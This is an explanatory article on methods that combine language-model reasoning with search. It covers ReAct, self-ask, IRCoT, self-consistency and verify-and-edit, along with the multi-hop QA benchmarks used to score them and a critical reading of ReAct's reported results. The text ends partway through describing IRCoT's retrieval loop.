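# ReAct, self-ask and verify-and-edit: combining language model reasoning with search and tools

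## What problem do these methods try to solve?

ReAct, self-ask and verify-and-edit connect a language model's written reasoning to an outside source, usually a search engine or Wikipedia. They date from 2022 and 2023 and address the same weakness. A model that answers from memory can write down an invented fact and then keep reasoning from it.

A language model is a program that continues text. Training adjusts its weights, which are billions of numbers inside the program, until it predicts well what comes next in a huge collection of documents. Much of the content of those documents ends up in the weights. When somebody asks the model for the capital of Peru, it computes that "Lima" is a likely continuation, without looking anything up. What a model can state from training alone is its model memory (the papers call it parametric knowledge).

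Language models can recall many facts from their training data. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested OpenAI's GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, on trivia questions without giving it any documents to read. It answered 64.3% correctly, and 71.2% when the input also included some solved questions. But it produced its wrong answers in the same way as its right ones, and in the same fluent prose. Such statements, presented as fact but false or unsupported by the sources, are called hallucinations. A model's memory also has an end date because, as Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, the training data limit what a model can know.

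The solved questions in that experiment are an instance of few-shot prompting, in which the user puts some worked examples into the input, followed by an unsolved case, and the model continues the pattern without any change to its weights. Brown and colleagues typically used between 10 and 100 examples, as many as would fit in the input. ReAct and self-ask began as prompts of this kind. A few examples show the model how to write a search request, and a small program runs the searches.

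### Chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google, 2022) added reasoning steps to the examples given to a model. One example asked how many tennis balls Roger has if he starts with 5 and buys 2 cans of 3. An ordinary example gives only the answer, 11. The paper's version also showed that 2 cans of 3 make 6 and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After the ordinary example, it answered 27. After the example with steps, it wrote out its own steps and correctly answered 9. Steps written before the answer are called a chain of thought. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they more than doubled the scores of the largest models.

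"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" included a control experiment in which the model gave its answer before its reasoning. The gain from writing out the reasoning disappeared, which suggests that the answer depends on what the model has already written. This dependence helps in arithmetic, but it is harmful when the model hallucinates a fact early on, because the false sentence becomes an input to everything after it.

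The apple problem also includes every number needed to solve it, whereas factual questions require information they don't contain. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports how Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, performed from memory on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two facts from Wikipedia. PaLM matched the reference answer on 27.1% of questions when it answered directly and on 28.9% when it used chain of thought. This gain of less than two points is small compared with the gains in mathematics, most likely because reasoning in steps helps little when the model lacks the necessary facts.

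### How one wrong fact spreads

*Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (Khot, Sabharwal and colleagues, 2022), which presents a method called IRCoT, illustrates the mechanism well with the question "Who is the father-in-law of Queen Hyojeong?" Hyojeong was the wife of Heonjong, a nineteenth-century king of Joseon, as Korea was then known. Heonjong was the son of Crown Prince Hyomyeong, so the answer is Crown Prince Hyomyeong.

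A version of GPT-3, working from memory, wrote that the queen's husband was King Gojong and that Gojong's father was Heungseon Daewongun, and concluded that Heungseon Daewongun was her father-in-law. The first statement is false. The second is true and the conclusion follows from the two, so checking the logic line by line would not reveal the error.

Khot and colleagues often found that, without search, the model made a factual error in the first sentence of its reasoning chain, which derailed the rest. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) criticize chain of thought more generally as a "static black box". The model draws only on its internal state, so nothing that happens during the reasoning can correct it.

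### Voting among several chains

One remedy needs no outside source at all. Wang and colleagues call it self-consistency, and it has three steps:

1. Prompt the model with chain-of-thought examples, as before.
2. Generate many chains for the same question, with some randomness in the choice of words so that the chains differ.
3. Throw the reasoning away and keep the most common final answer.

The method returns the most common final answer among the chains. With 40 chains per question, PaLM's score rose from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA. Most of the gain usually comes from the first 5 or 10 chains.

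*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a statistical argument for voting over a model's reasoning chains. If a model answers a question correctly more than half the time, the majority answer over enough independent chains will almost surely be right. Even 30% can be enough if the correct chains all give the same answer and the wrong ones are spread over many different ones.

That proviso may not hold for factual errors. Arithmetic slips tend to lead to different wrong answers, but a false association in the model's weights can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. If seven in ten chains state that Queen Hyojeong married King Gojong, sampling more chains only makes the wrong answer look more secure. The vote can also correct an answer while leaving factual errors in the reasoning behind it. In one successful example from Wang and colleagues, the question is whether Albany,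 Georgia, is the most populous Albany in the United States. The model's default chain stated that it is. Two sampled chains correctly chose Albany, New York, but one of them gave slightly inaccurate population figures.

The more lasting use of self-consistency may be as a measure of confidence. On GSM8K, the share of chains that agreed with the winning answer tracked accuracy closely, so low agreement is a warning sign, and several later methods use it to decide when to search. High agreement is a less reliable signal. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) includes a test on questions where the correct facts differ from what the model had learned. A check based on self-consistency triggered a correction in only 37% of cases, compared with 95% for the paper's own detector. This is probably close to the worst case, because the paper was comparing a rival method with its own on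 questions chosen to make the model's memory wrong, but the model was still consistent and wrong most of the time.

### Why one search is often not enough

The obvious alternative is retrieval, which means fetching text from a search engine or document collection and placing it in the model's input. The system that takes a query and returns passages is called the retriever. In one-step retrieval, the simplest form, the user's question is the query, and the model answers with the top few passages in its input.

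A single search helps. Khot and colleagues compared GPT-3 with and without one on three sets of questions that need several facts. With the search, its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, rose from 47.5 to 53.6 on HotpotQA, from 41.2 to 54.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and from 25.2 to 29.4 on MuSiQue. But on the question about Queen Hyojeong, the model with one search gave another wrong answer, King Sejo.

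Multi-hop questions are difficult because they need two or more facts, and the first must be known before anyone can look up the second. Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, give the example of a question about the birth date of Radiohead's singer and songwriter. A reader must first work out that this is Thom Yorke, then find his birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, their term for something the question describes but does not name. The instructions for checking questions in *CoverSynth* (2026) prohibit naming the bridge entity in a multi-hop question, since that would let a system skip a hop.

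A retriever ranks documents by their similarity to the query, but the second document needed for the answer may barely resemble the question. Qi, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Answering Complex Open-domain Questions Through Iterative Query Generation*, use the example of a question about which novel by the author of *Armada* Steven Spielberg would film. The page on *Armada* is easy to find, but the page on its author, Ernest Cline, is not, because the question doesn't name him.

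To measure the loss, they also constructed two ideal queries for each HotpotQA question, one per document, and compared them with the question itself, allowing ten results in total either way. The ideal queries found the first document 7 percentage points more often and the second 49 points more often. No real system would do this well, since the researchers used the target documents to write the queries. Still, nearly all the room for improvement was in finding the second document. According to the survey *Multi-hop Question Answering* (2022), Feldman and El-Yaniv also found that another simple retriever put at least one needed passage in its top 32 results for over 90% of questions but often missed the other.

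The difficulty seems to come from hidden names and not just from the size of Wikipedia. Yang and colleagues tested the same reading system with ten paragraphs that included the two it needed, and with the top ten from a search over more than five million paragraphs. On bridge questions, its share of exactly correct answers fell from 43.4% with the supplied paragraphs to 19.8% with search. HotpotQA also has comparison questions, such as whether Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant played for more basketball teams, which usually name both parties. On these, the share fell only from 48.6% to 43.9%.

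All these retrievers matched words, and newer ones that compare meanings do better on many tasks. A better retriever would narrow the gap without closing it, I would expect, if

Khot and colleagues are right that the text needed for the second step often shares neither words nor meaning with the question, so a person or system has to complete the first step before the second query can be written.

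### Where evidence can enter

Evidence can come in before the reasoning starts, which is one-step retrieval with the weakness just described.

Outside information can be added during the reasoning. ReAct alternates written thoughts with tool calls, self-ask has the model write follow-up questions and look up each one, and IRCoT uses each new sentence of reasoning as the next search query. This alternation is called interleaving. On the question about Queen Hyojeong, IRCoT had the model write that her husband was Heonjong, search again, and only then name his father, Crown Prince Hyomyeong. IRCoT requires a separate call to the model for each sentence of reasoning.

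*Verify-and-Edit* (2023) brings in evidence after the model has finished reasoning. The model writes several chains of reasoning for each question, and where their answers disagree, the method uses retrieved text to edit the reasoning. This avoids searching when the model is confident, but, like self-consistency, it doesn't catch mistakes that all the chains share.

Systems that search repeatedly existed before any of these methods. In 2019, Qi and colleagues trained a system to write a new query after each round of reading. WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that browsed the web to write long answers to questions, learned from records of people doing the same task and from reinforcement learning (training by reward). Both systems needed training data made for the purpose. ReAct, self-ask and IRCoT showed that a few examples in a prompt could get a model to search and read in a similar loop.

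### Test sets and scores

Five test sets recur in this literature:

- **HotpotQA** (2018) has about 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs. It remains in use: *KGCaRe* (2026) evaluates on 500 of its questions.
- **2WikiMultiHopQA** (2020) has about 190,000 questions of two to four hops, by the figures in *Locate Then Ask* (2022).
- **MuSiQue** (2022) chains single-fact questions together into questions of two to four hops, and is generally harder.
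- **Bamboogle** (2022) has 125 two-hop questions, all written by hand. *OptiSet* (2026) describes them as questions with evidence in Wikipedia on which a direct web search often fails.
- **FEVER** (2018) has claims in place of questions. The system must decide whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not give enough information, and the score is the share of correct labels.

For the four question sets, papers report up to three scores. Exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer after minor clean-up, such as converting to lowercase and removing punctuation. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), where precision is the share of the model's words that occur in the reference and recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer. Judged accuracy is the share of answers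 that a second language model rates as agreeing with the reference.

Suppose the reference answer is "Crown Prince Hyomyeong" and a model answers "Hyomyeong". A competent judge would mark this correct, but its exact match score is 0. Precision is 1 and recall is 1/3, so F1 is 0.5. Yao and colleagues read samples of failed HotpotQA answers and found that 28% of the chain-of-thought failures and 29% of the ReAct failures were correct answers worded differently from the reference.

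## How does ReAct combine reasoning with search?

ReAct, short for "reason and act", consists of a prompt and a small program. The prompt contains a few solved examples in which written reasoning alternates with tool calls. The program reads the language model's output, carries out each call and adds the result to the model's input. Each step consists of a thought (the written reasoning), an action (the tool call) and an observation (what the tool returns).

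Yao and colleagues, at Princeton University and Google, wanted to combine two lines of research. Chain of thought let a model reason, but the model couldn't interact with anything outside itself. Other projects had models operate web browsers, text games and robots, but those models mostly chose each action directly from what they observed, with little or no written reasoning about the goal.

### Reasoning as a kind of action

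Yao and colleagues begin with a standard description of an agent, a system that acts in some environment and gets feedback from it. At time step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ from a set of permitted actions, A. Its context, cₜ, is the record of everything up to that point:

cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

The agent chooses each action using a policy, π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of action aₜ in context cₜ. In question answering, the first observation is the question, and the action set A contains the possible search requests and final answers.

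An agent of this kind has to choose its next action directly from the record. Yao and colleagues argue that this is hard when the right action depends on a lot of intermediate reasoning. Their example is a question about which devices, other than the Apple Remote, can control the program the remote was originally made for. A version of their system that wrote no reasoning made three tool calls and then failed to give the right answer. To reach it, the system needed to combine the question with the results of all three calls.

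ReAct enlarges the set of actions. The new set is  = A ∪ L, where L is the set of everything that anyone can write in language, so at any step the agent may either call a tool or write a thought. A tool call adds the call and an observation to the context. A thought, âₜ, adds only itself:

cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ)

ReAct uses written thoughts to help the model choose search queries. Each thought becomes part of the input from which the model generates its next action, although the thought itself retrieves no new information and changes nothing on Wikipedia. For example, once the model has written that it needs to look up the High Plains, it is much more likely to search for "High Plains". Chain of thought helps with arithmetic for the same reason.

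The drawback is that L is unlimited. An agent that started with no knowledge of language would almost never find a useful thought by trial and error. Yao and colleagues therefore used PaLM, which had already learned from a huge amount of text, and left its weights unchanged. Shunyu Yao returned to this point in the 2025 essay *The Second Half*, which describes three components of reinforcement learning: the algorithm, the environment and the priors (what the agent knows before it starts). Researchers had long concentrated on the algorithm. Yao writes that the recipe that eventually worked included massive language pre-training, scale, and the idea of reasoning and acting.

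Because thoughts are ordinary text in the context, people can also read and edit them. In a text-based household game, one run failed because of a hallucinated thought. Yao and colleagues edited two of the run's thoughts by hand, and the model then completed the task.

*Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), which is about industrial 3D printing, still describes an agent this way, with the same policy, the same context and the same three actions that ReAct used for Wikipedia.

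### The program around the model

A language model can't contact Wikipedia itself, so it requests a search by writing a line of text such as Search[High Plains]. Willison (2023), in *The surprising ease and effectiveness of AI in a loop*, describes an extra layer of software that carries out the action and feeds the result back as the observation.

The software also has to stop the model after each action, insert the real result and have the model continue from there. In the prompt's examples, an observation follows every search, so a model left running would write the next observation itself from memory, producing a hallucination that looks exactly like a search result.

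At each step, the model must therefore start generating text again from a longer input. This was expensive in 2022. Willison cites Matt Webb, who pointed out in March 2023 that such loops had become much cheaper to run after the price of using ChatGPT's model fell by 90%.

### A deliberately weak tool

For questions and fact-checking, Yao and colleagues gave the model three actions:

- **search[entity]** looks for a Wikipedia page with exactly that name and returns its first five sentences. If there is no such page, it returns a list of similar page names. (The paper gives the length of this list as five, though one example in the prompt has seven.)
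- **lookup[string]** returns the next sentence on the current page that contains the string, like pressing Ctrl+F in a browser.
- **finish[answer]** ends the task and submits the answer.

The model could read Wikipedia but had no way to edit it.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that ReAct's search tool is much weaker than the best retrievers of the time. An ordinary retriever accepts a whole question, whereas ReAct's tool needs the name of a Wikipedia page and mostly returns only a small part of that page. They designed it this way to imitate how people use Wikipedia and to force the model to retrieve "via explicit reasoning in language".

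ReAct's weak search tool suits an experiment about reasoning. With a strong retriever, a model could search for the full question and sometimes find the answer without working through the steps. With this tool, it has to work out the name of the bridge entity, which links the question to the answer, before it can read anything about it. But the tool also lowers accuracy, so ReAct's scores reflect both its loop of reasoning and searching and a search tool weaker than anyone would choose for a practical system.

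ReAct's search returns only the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, but on HotpotQA these often include the sentence the model needs, provided it names the right page. Qi and colleagues explain that HotpotQA questions are built to need the introductory paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles. The first five sentences of a page cover much of its introduction.

Wikipedia keeps changing, while the reference answers stay fixed. The appendix to the ReAct paper includes a HotpotQA question whose reference answer had gone out of date. A system that reports what the current page says gets no credit on such a question.

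### The hand-written examples

The prompt for HotpotQA contains six solved questions, and the prompt for FEVER contains three solved claims. Yao and colleagues picked them at random from the training sets and wrote out the steps by hand. They did not tune the format or the choice of examples, and they found that adding more examples did not help.

Some of the thoughts in these examples break the question into parts or pull a fact out of an observation. Others suggest a different search when one fails, apply common sense or simple arithmetic (one thought compares the founding years of two magazines, 1844 and 1989), or put together the final answer.

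The first example asks for the elevation range of the area that the eastern sector of the Colorado orogeny extends into. An orogeny is an episode of mountain building. The solution has five steps:

1. The opening thought is a plan: search for the Colorado orogeny, find the area that its eastern sector extends into, then find that area's elevation range. The action is Search[Colorado orogeny]. The observation is a single sentence, which explains that this was an episode of mountain building in and around Colorado.
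2. The next thought is that this sentence doesn't mention an eastern sector, so it is necessary to look for one. The action is Lookup[eastern sector]. The tool returns the only match on the page, a sentence according to which the sector extends into the High Plains.
3. The thought repeats that finding and draws the consequence, that the High Plains and their elevation are what to search for now. The action is Search[High Plains]. The observation is disappointing: the name refers to one of two distinct land regions.
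4. The thought is short. The search should be for the High Plains in the United States. The action is Search[High Plains (United States)], and the observation includes the fact that the land rises from around 1,800 to 7,000 feet from east to west.
5. The last thought restates this range as the answer, and the action is Finish[1,800 to 7,000 ft].

The High Plains are the bridge entity here. A search based on the question's wording would probably not find their page. The model finds the name in the second step and can search for it in the third. In steps two and four, the model also recovers from a result that didn't help, which a fixed sequence of two searches could not do.

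The fourth step also draws on background knowledge. The observation before it, as it appears in the prompt, doesn't name the two regions, but somebody who knows that Colorado is in the United States can supply the right name. ReAct supplements the model's memory with Wikipedia, so a thought can combine what the model has just read with background knowledge.

A person wrote all the thoughts and actions in this example. For each new question, the model receives the six examples followed by the question. It writes the thoughts and actions, and the program fills in the observations. Yao and colleagues seem to have used greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most likely continuation at each point, and they suspect that this contributed to some of ReAct's errors.

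Four of the six HotpotQA examples are comparison questions. Only the Colorado question and one about the *Simpsons* character Milhouse require finding something that the question leaves out. For Milhouse, the page's opening doesn't explain whom he was named after, so the next action is to look up "named after", which gives the answer, Richard Nixon.

One comparison example asks which documentary is about Finnish rock groups, *Adam Clayton Powell* or *The Saimaa Gesture*. The solution finds that *Adam Clayton Powell* is about an American politician and concludes that the answer must be *The Saimaa Gesture*, without opening a page about that film. The inference is valid if one of the two films is about Finnish rock groups, as the question assumes, but the example shows the model that it may give an answer without having seen direct evidence for it.

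FEVER has three labels, and each of its three examples covers a different one. One search is enough to check the claim that *Stranger Things* is set in Bloomington, Indiana. The page gives the setting as the fictional town of Hawkins, Indiana, so the claim is false.

Yao and colleagues limited the model to seven steps on HotpotQA and five on FEVER because they found that more steps did not improve the results. Among the runs that ended in a correct answer, only 0.84% on HotpotQA and 1.33% on FEVER used every step. A run that had not finished by then had usually gone wrong already, often by repeating itself.

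### The same loop with other tools

The loop also works with tools other than Wikipedia and without worked examples. The Prompt Engineering Guide's *ReAct Prompting* shows a run in LangChain, a software library that includes a ready-made version of ReAct. The model, a later version of GPT-3, could use web search and a calculator, and its prompt contained no worked examples. The task was to name the boyfriend of the actor Olivia Wilde and raise his age to the power of 0.23. The model searched for the boyfriend, then for his age (29), passed 29^0.23 to the calculator and answered 2.169.

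The arithmetic is correct, but the first search showed only that Wilde had started dating Harry Styles after an earlier engagement ended, and the model assumed they were still together. Nothing in the loop checks whether an accurate search result also answers the question.

### How well did it score?

To find out which parts of ReAct mattered, Yao and colleagues compared it with prompts made by deleting parts of the same examples. Removing the thoughts left only actions and observations, a prompt they called Act. Removing the actions and observations instead left ordinary chain of thought, and removing all three left standard prompting, with only questions and answers. This is a good design because all the prompts contain the same questions.

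Removing the searches has a side effect on chain of thought. The Colorado example becomes a short passage stating that the eastern sector extends into the High Plains and that these rise from 1,800 to 7,000 feet, with no suggestion that such facts might need checking. A model that imitates this passage will make claims with the same confidence, whether or not they are true.

For self-consistency, the ReAct paper sampled 21 chains of reasoning per question. It also tested two combinations, which start with either ReAct or self-consistency and switch to the other when the first does not produce a reliable answer. All the scores in the table are for PaLM, which Google has long since replaced.

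| Method | What the model does | HotpotQA (exact match) | FEVER (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | Answers directly from memory | 28.7 | 57.1 |
| Chain of thought | Reasons from memory, then answers | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Self-consistency | Votes among 21 chains of thought | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Act | Searches without writing thoughts | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | Alternates thoughts and searches | 27.4 | 60.9 |
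| Self-consistency, then ReAct | Votes, and searches if the chains disagree too much | 34.2 | 64.6 |
| ReAct, then self-consistency | Searches, and votes if it runs out of steps | 35.1 | 62.0 |

ReAct beat Act by about two points on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Compared with chain of thought, it scored 4.6 points higher on FEVER but 2 points lower on HotpotQA. On HotpotQA it also scored below standard prompting, so PaLM did slightly better when it answered directly than when it looked things up on Wikipedia.

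That result is surprising for a method meant to supply missing facts, and the weak search tool is probably part of the explanation. In the test by Khot and colleagues, a single search with an ordinary retriever raised GPT-3's F1 score on HotpotQA by six points. The comparison is loose because the model and the measure were different, but it suggests that retrieved text can help on these questions when the retriever is reasonably good. Yao and colleagues attribute the result to the fixed alternation of thought, action and observation, which they say makes the model's reasoning less flexible.

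FEVER suits ReAct better. Yao and colleagues point out that a true claim and a false one may differ only slightly, so precise and current facts matter more. The wording of the claims probably helps too. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which introduced a trained system called RAG, compared a retriever that matches words with one that had learned to compare meanings. Word matching did better on FEVER, but not on the question-answering sets, and the paper suggests this is because FEVER's claims revolve around named entities. For example, "*Stranger Things* is set in Bloomington, Indiana" includes the title of the page that refutes it, so a tool that needs exact page names is at little disadvantage on claims like this.

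The combinations scored highest on both datasets. On HotpotQA, voting alone scored 33.4, and adding ReAct gained at most 1.7 points. On FEVER, voting alone scored 60.4, and switching to ReAct when the chains disagreed added 4.2 points. Most of the improvement over plain chain of thought on HotpotQA therefore came from sampling more chains, while on FEVER about half of it came from search.

### How firm are these numbers?

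In the paper's main table, PaLM scored 27.4 on HotpotQA with ReAct and 29.4 with chain of thought, which is a small gap. *ReAct Prompting*, the page where Yao and colleagues released their code, also reports ReAct results for 500 randomly chosen questions from each set. On these, PaLM scored 29.4 on HotpotQA, the same as chain of thought in the main table, and 62.2 on FEVER, compared with 60.9 for ReAct in the main table.

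Some variation of this size is expected. For a true score p and n questions, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.29 and n = 500, that is about 2 percentage points, so the score on a second random sample could easily be 2 points higher or lower. The new figure doesn't show a tie, because chain of thought might also have scored higher on the same 500 questions. But it does show that a two-point difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

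The wording of the prompt matters about as much. Wang and colleagues tested the same PaLM model on HotpotQA with their own examples and got 27.1 for standard prompting, while Yao and colleagues got 28.7. ReAct is very slightly better than answering directly when compared with the lower figure.

The choice of model matters more. According to the same code page, a version of GPT-3 with ReAct scored 30.4 on HotpotQA, slightly above PaLM, but only 54 on FEVER, 8 points below PaLM. In one person's informal attempt to reproduce the paper, posted on Ready Tensor, OpenAI's later GPT-3.5-turbo scored 36.4 on HotpotQA with chain of thought and 29.4 with ReAct. This seven-point gap is in the same direction as the original one but much wider. It may be wider because the newer model could recall more facts, which helps chain of thought directly, while ReAct still depended on the same narrow tool.

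### Comparison with trained systems

Yao and colleagues also list scores for the best supervised systems, which learned from labelled examples of the task. These systems scored 67.5 on HotpotQA with about 140,000 training examples and 89.5 on FEVER with about 90,000. ReAct used six examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. The best prompted method reached barely half the supervised score on HotpotQA and was 25 points short on FEVER.

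The HotpotQA figure comes from *Adaptive Information Seeking for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2021), whose system, AISO, scored 67.5 on the official test questions and 68.1 on the public development questions. Like ReAct, AISO searched repeatedly and decided as it went how many steps to take. The paper reports that almost all such iterative systems did better than those with a fixed pipeline, so the large gap between AISO and ReAct is not evidence against searching in several steps. AISO had the advantage of being trained on the task, and its search was not restricted to page names.

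The FEVER figure appears to be a mistake. Yao and colleagues cite the RAG paper for it, but that paper tested two versions of the task. The full version uses FEVER's three labels, while the simpler one leaves out "not enough information", so random guessing would be right about half the time. RAG scored 89.5 on the simpler version. ReAct used all three labels, so the comparable scores are 72.5 for RAG and 76.8 for the best system at the time.

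Prompting looks considerably better on FEVER with the corrected figures. The best combination scored 64.6, about 8 points behind RAG and 12 behind the leading system, which was also trained on labelled evidence passages. These gaps are approximate because the systems were not all tested on the same set of claims.

The RAG paper also includes a score of 64.0 on the three-label version for BART, a far smaller language model than PaLM. BART had trained on the claims and labels but did no searching. Its score is higher than ReAct's 60.9 and almost the same as that of the best combination. A system can evidently label many FEVER claims correctly without reading any evidence, so a good score is weak proof that a model has used what it found.

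### Did ReAct "overcome" hallucination?

Yao and colleagues write in the abstract that, on both HotpotQA and FEVER, ReAct "overcomes" the invented facts and spreading errors common in chain of thought. They kept the word "overcomes" in the version published in 2023 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference.

The scores don't support the claim that ReAct removed invented facts and their consequences without causing new problems. If it had, it should have clearly beaten chain of thought on questions that depend on facts, yet it lost on HotpotQA. FEVER is better evidence for the claim, but self-consistency came within half a point of ReAct there without looking anything up.

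A method could reduce hallucination a good deal without scoring higher on exact match, which only measures the final answer. A model can reach the right answer through a false statement, as with the two Albanys, or report a retrieved fact correctly and still score zero because of its wording. Yao and colleagues do have direct evidence that ReAct reduces hallucination. In 200 runs that they read and labelled by hand, ReAct invented far fewer facts than chain of thought but made more mistakes of other kinds.

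The ReAct paper is more careful in its body, where it calls ReAct "competitive" with chain of thought, describes a trade-off between factuality and flexibility, and recommends combining the two methods. Its best system on HotpotQA fell back on the model's memory whenever the search failed to produce an answer.

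## How do self-ask and IRCoT decide what to look up next?

Before each search, self-ask requires the model to write a question, while IRCoT has it write a single sentence of ordinary reasoning and uses that sentence as the search query. ReAct doesn't restrict the thought that comes before a search.

### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced self-ask in 2022 after finding that GPT-3 models answering from memory often failed two-hop questions even when they could answer both of the simpler questions inside them. They called this the compositionality gap. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes one of their question sets, Compositional Celebrities, as asking for attributes of celebrities' birthplaces, with a country as the bridge entity.

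Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, treat a two-hop question as two functions, f and g. If x is the song "Heartbreak Hotel", f(x) is its singer, Elvis Presley, and g(f(x)) is the year of his birth, 1935. Take all the cases in which a model gets both steps right when they come as separate questions. The gap is the share of these cases in which it gets the joined question wrong:

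gap = (both steps right, joined question wrong) / (both steps right)

If a model correctly answers both parts of 80 questions but only 50 of those 80 full questions, its gap is 30/80, or 37.5%.

Khandelwal and Pavlick wanted to know whether newer models still have this problem. They gave each model ten solved pairs, such as a song and a year, and then a new song to complete. On 18 tasks of this kind, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 3 billion weights failed between 20% and 100% of the joined questions whose parts it could answer. They then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples each:

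| Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1 billion to 32 billion weights | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3, then the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o, then the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

Increasing a model's size narrows the gap by less and less, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion weights. The reasoning models, which could write up to 2,000 tokens (word pieces) of reasoning before answering, did better than models of the same generation that answered directly.

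I would not read these percentages as failure rates on questions that people actually ask.

Two of the four tasks involve no encyclopedic facts (one is to add 100 to a number and double the result). The models also had to infer each task from example pairs, without instructions. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, the gap shrank faster as model size increased, and the Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights came much closer to closing it.

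Small models have this problem even when questions are worded ordinarily. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between 1 and 2 billion weights on 20 two-hop chains. The models recalled nearly all the individual facts but correctly answered only 11 to 14 of the 20 questions that combined two facts, depending on the model and the phrasing. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country.

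This may happen because a model often retrieves the bridge entity internally but doesn't use it in its later layers, according to research summarized in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026). How the model learned the facts also seems to matter. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models trained on invented facts could not combine two of them without written reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a natural one.

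The strongest models have become much better at answering two-hop questions without written reasoning. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 17% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 46%. With filler text (the numbers from 1 to 300) after the question, Opus 4 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 60%. These are shares of all the questions, so they are not directly comparable with the gap.

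Self-ask helps a model combine facts it already knows by having it write out the intermediate answer. This matters less as models get better at combining facts internally. Self-ask also produces questions that a search engine can answer when the model doesn't know a fact, which remains useful however well the model combines the facts it has.

### The self-ask loop

The self-ask prompt contains a few solved questions in a fixed format, which the model imitates. The loop has four steps:

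1. The model reads the question and states whether it needs follow-up questions.
2. If so, it writes one, after the words "Follow up:".
3. It writes an intermediate answer, either from memory or from search results. With search, the program pauses the model after the follow-up question and inserts the results, as in ReAct.
4. It writes another follow-up question or, when it has enough, the final answer.

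The following example is an invented illustration of the format, not the output of a model:

> **Question:** Which river runs through the city where Mozart was born?
> **Are follow up questions needed here:** Yes.
> **Follow up:** In which city was Mozart born?
> **Intermediate answer:** Mozart was born in Salzburg.
> **Follow up:** Which river runs through Salzburg?
> **Intermediate answer:** The Salzach runs through Salzburg.
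> **So the final answer is:** the Salzach

Salzburg is the bridge entity, and each follow-up question is simple enough for an ordinary search engine. According to Trivedi and colleagues, who developed IRCoT, the original self-ask system used a version of GPT-3 to write the follow-up questions and separate calls to Google to answer them.

*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (Shao, Gong and colleagues, 2023) includes the prompts for its version of self-ask, which show that follow-up questions can be used to check candidate answers as well as to split up a question. In one example, the task is to find a musician who worked with Modern Records and was born on December 5, 1932. The first follow-up question produces a list of artists. The second checks Etta James, who was born on a different date, and the third checks Little Richard,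 who fits.

In another example, the question is whether Chinua Achebe or Rachel Carson had more diverse jobs. The answers to the first two follow-up questions are that Achebe had four jobs and Carson had three. The third follow-up question is whether Achebe had more jobs than Carson. The program searches for every follow-up question, so it runs a search for this one too, although the model only needs to compare 4 with 3. ReAct would handle that comparison in a thought, without a tool call.

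Shao and colleagues wrote nine examples for HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, and in all of them the answer to whether follow-up questions are needed is "Yes". An instruction at the top allows the model to answer directly, but a model that imitates the examples will rarely do so.

Many questions spell out their own steps, as the one about Mozart does, but others leave the model to find them. *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "Did Brad Peyton need to know about seismology?" Peyton directed *San Andreas*, a film about an earthquake, but nothing in the question suggests looking up his films. In one of the paper's sampled chains, the model usefully asked what seismology is but still reached the wrong answer, "No".

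Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) object in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation* that self-ask requires someone to write example follow-up questions for each new kind of task. But *Stop-RAG* (2025), which concerns when to stop searching, still has a model write follow-up questions as its queries, and it uses IRCoT's prompt for the final answer.

### IRCoT searches with its own reasoning

IRCoT needs no follow-up questions. Its examples are ordinary chains of thought with some paragraphs from Wikipedia above them, and the program turns the reasoning into queries:

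1. Search with the original question and collect a few paragraphs (between two and eight, depending on the settings).
2. Give the model the question, the paragraphs and any reasoning so far, and have it continue. Keep only the first new sentence.
3. Search with that sentence and add the results to the collection, up to a total of 15 paragraphs.
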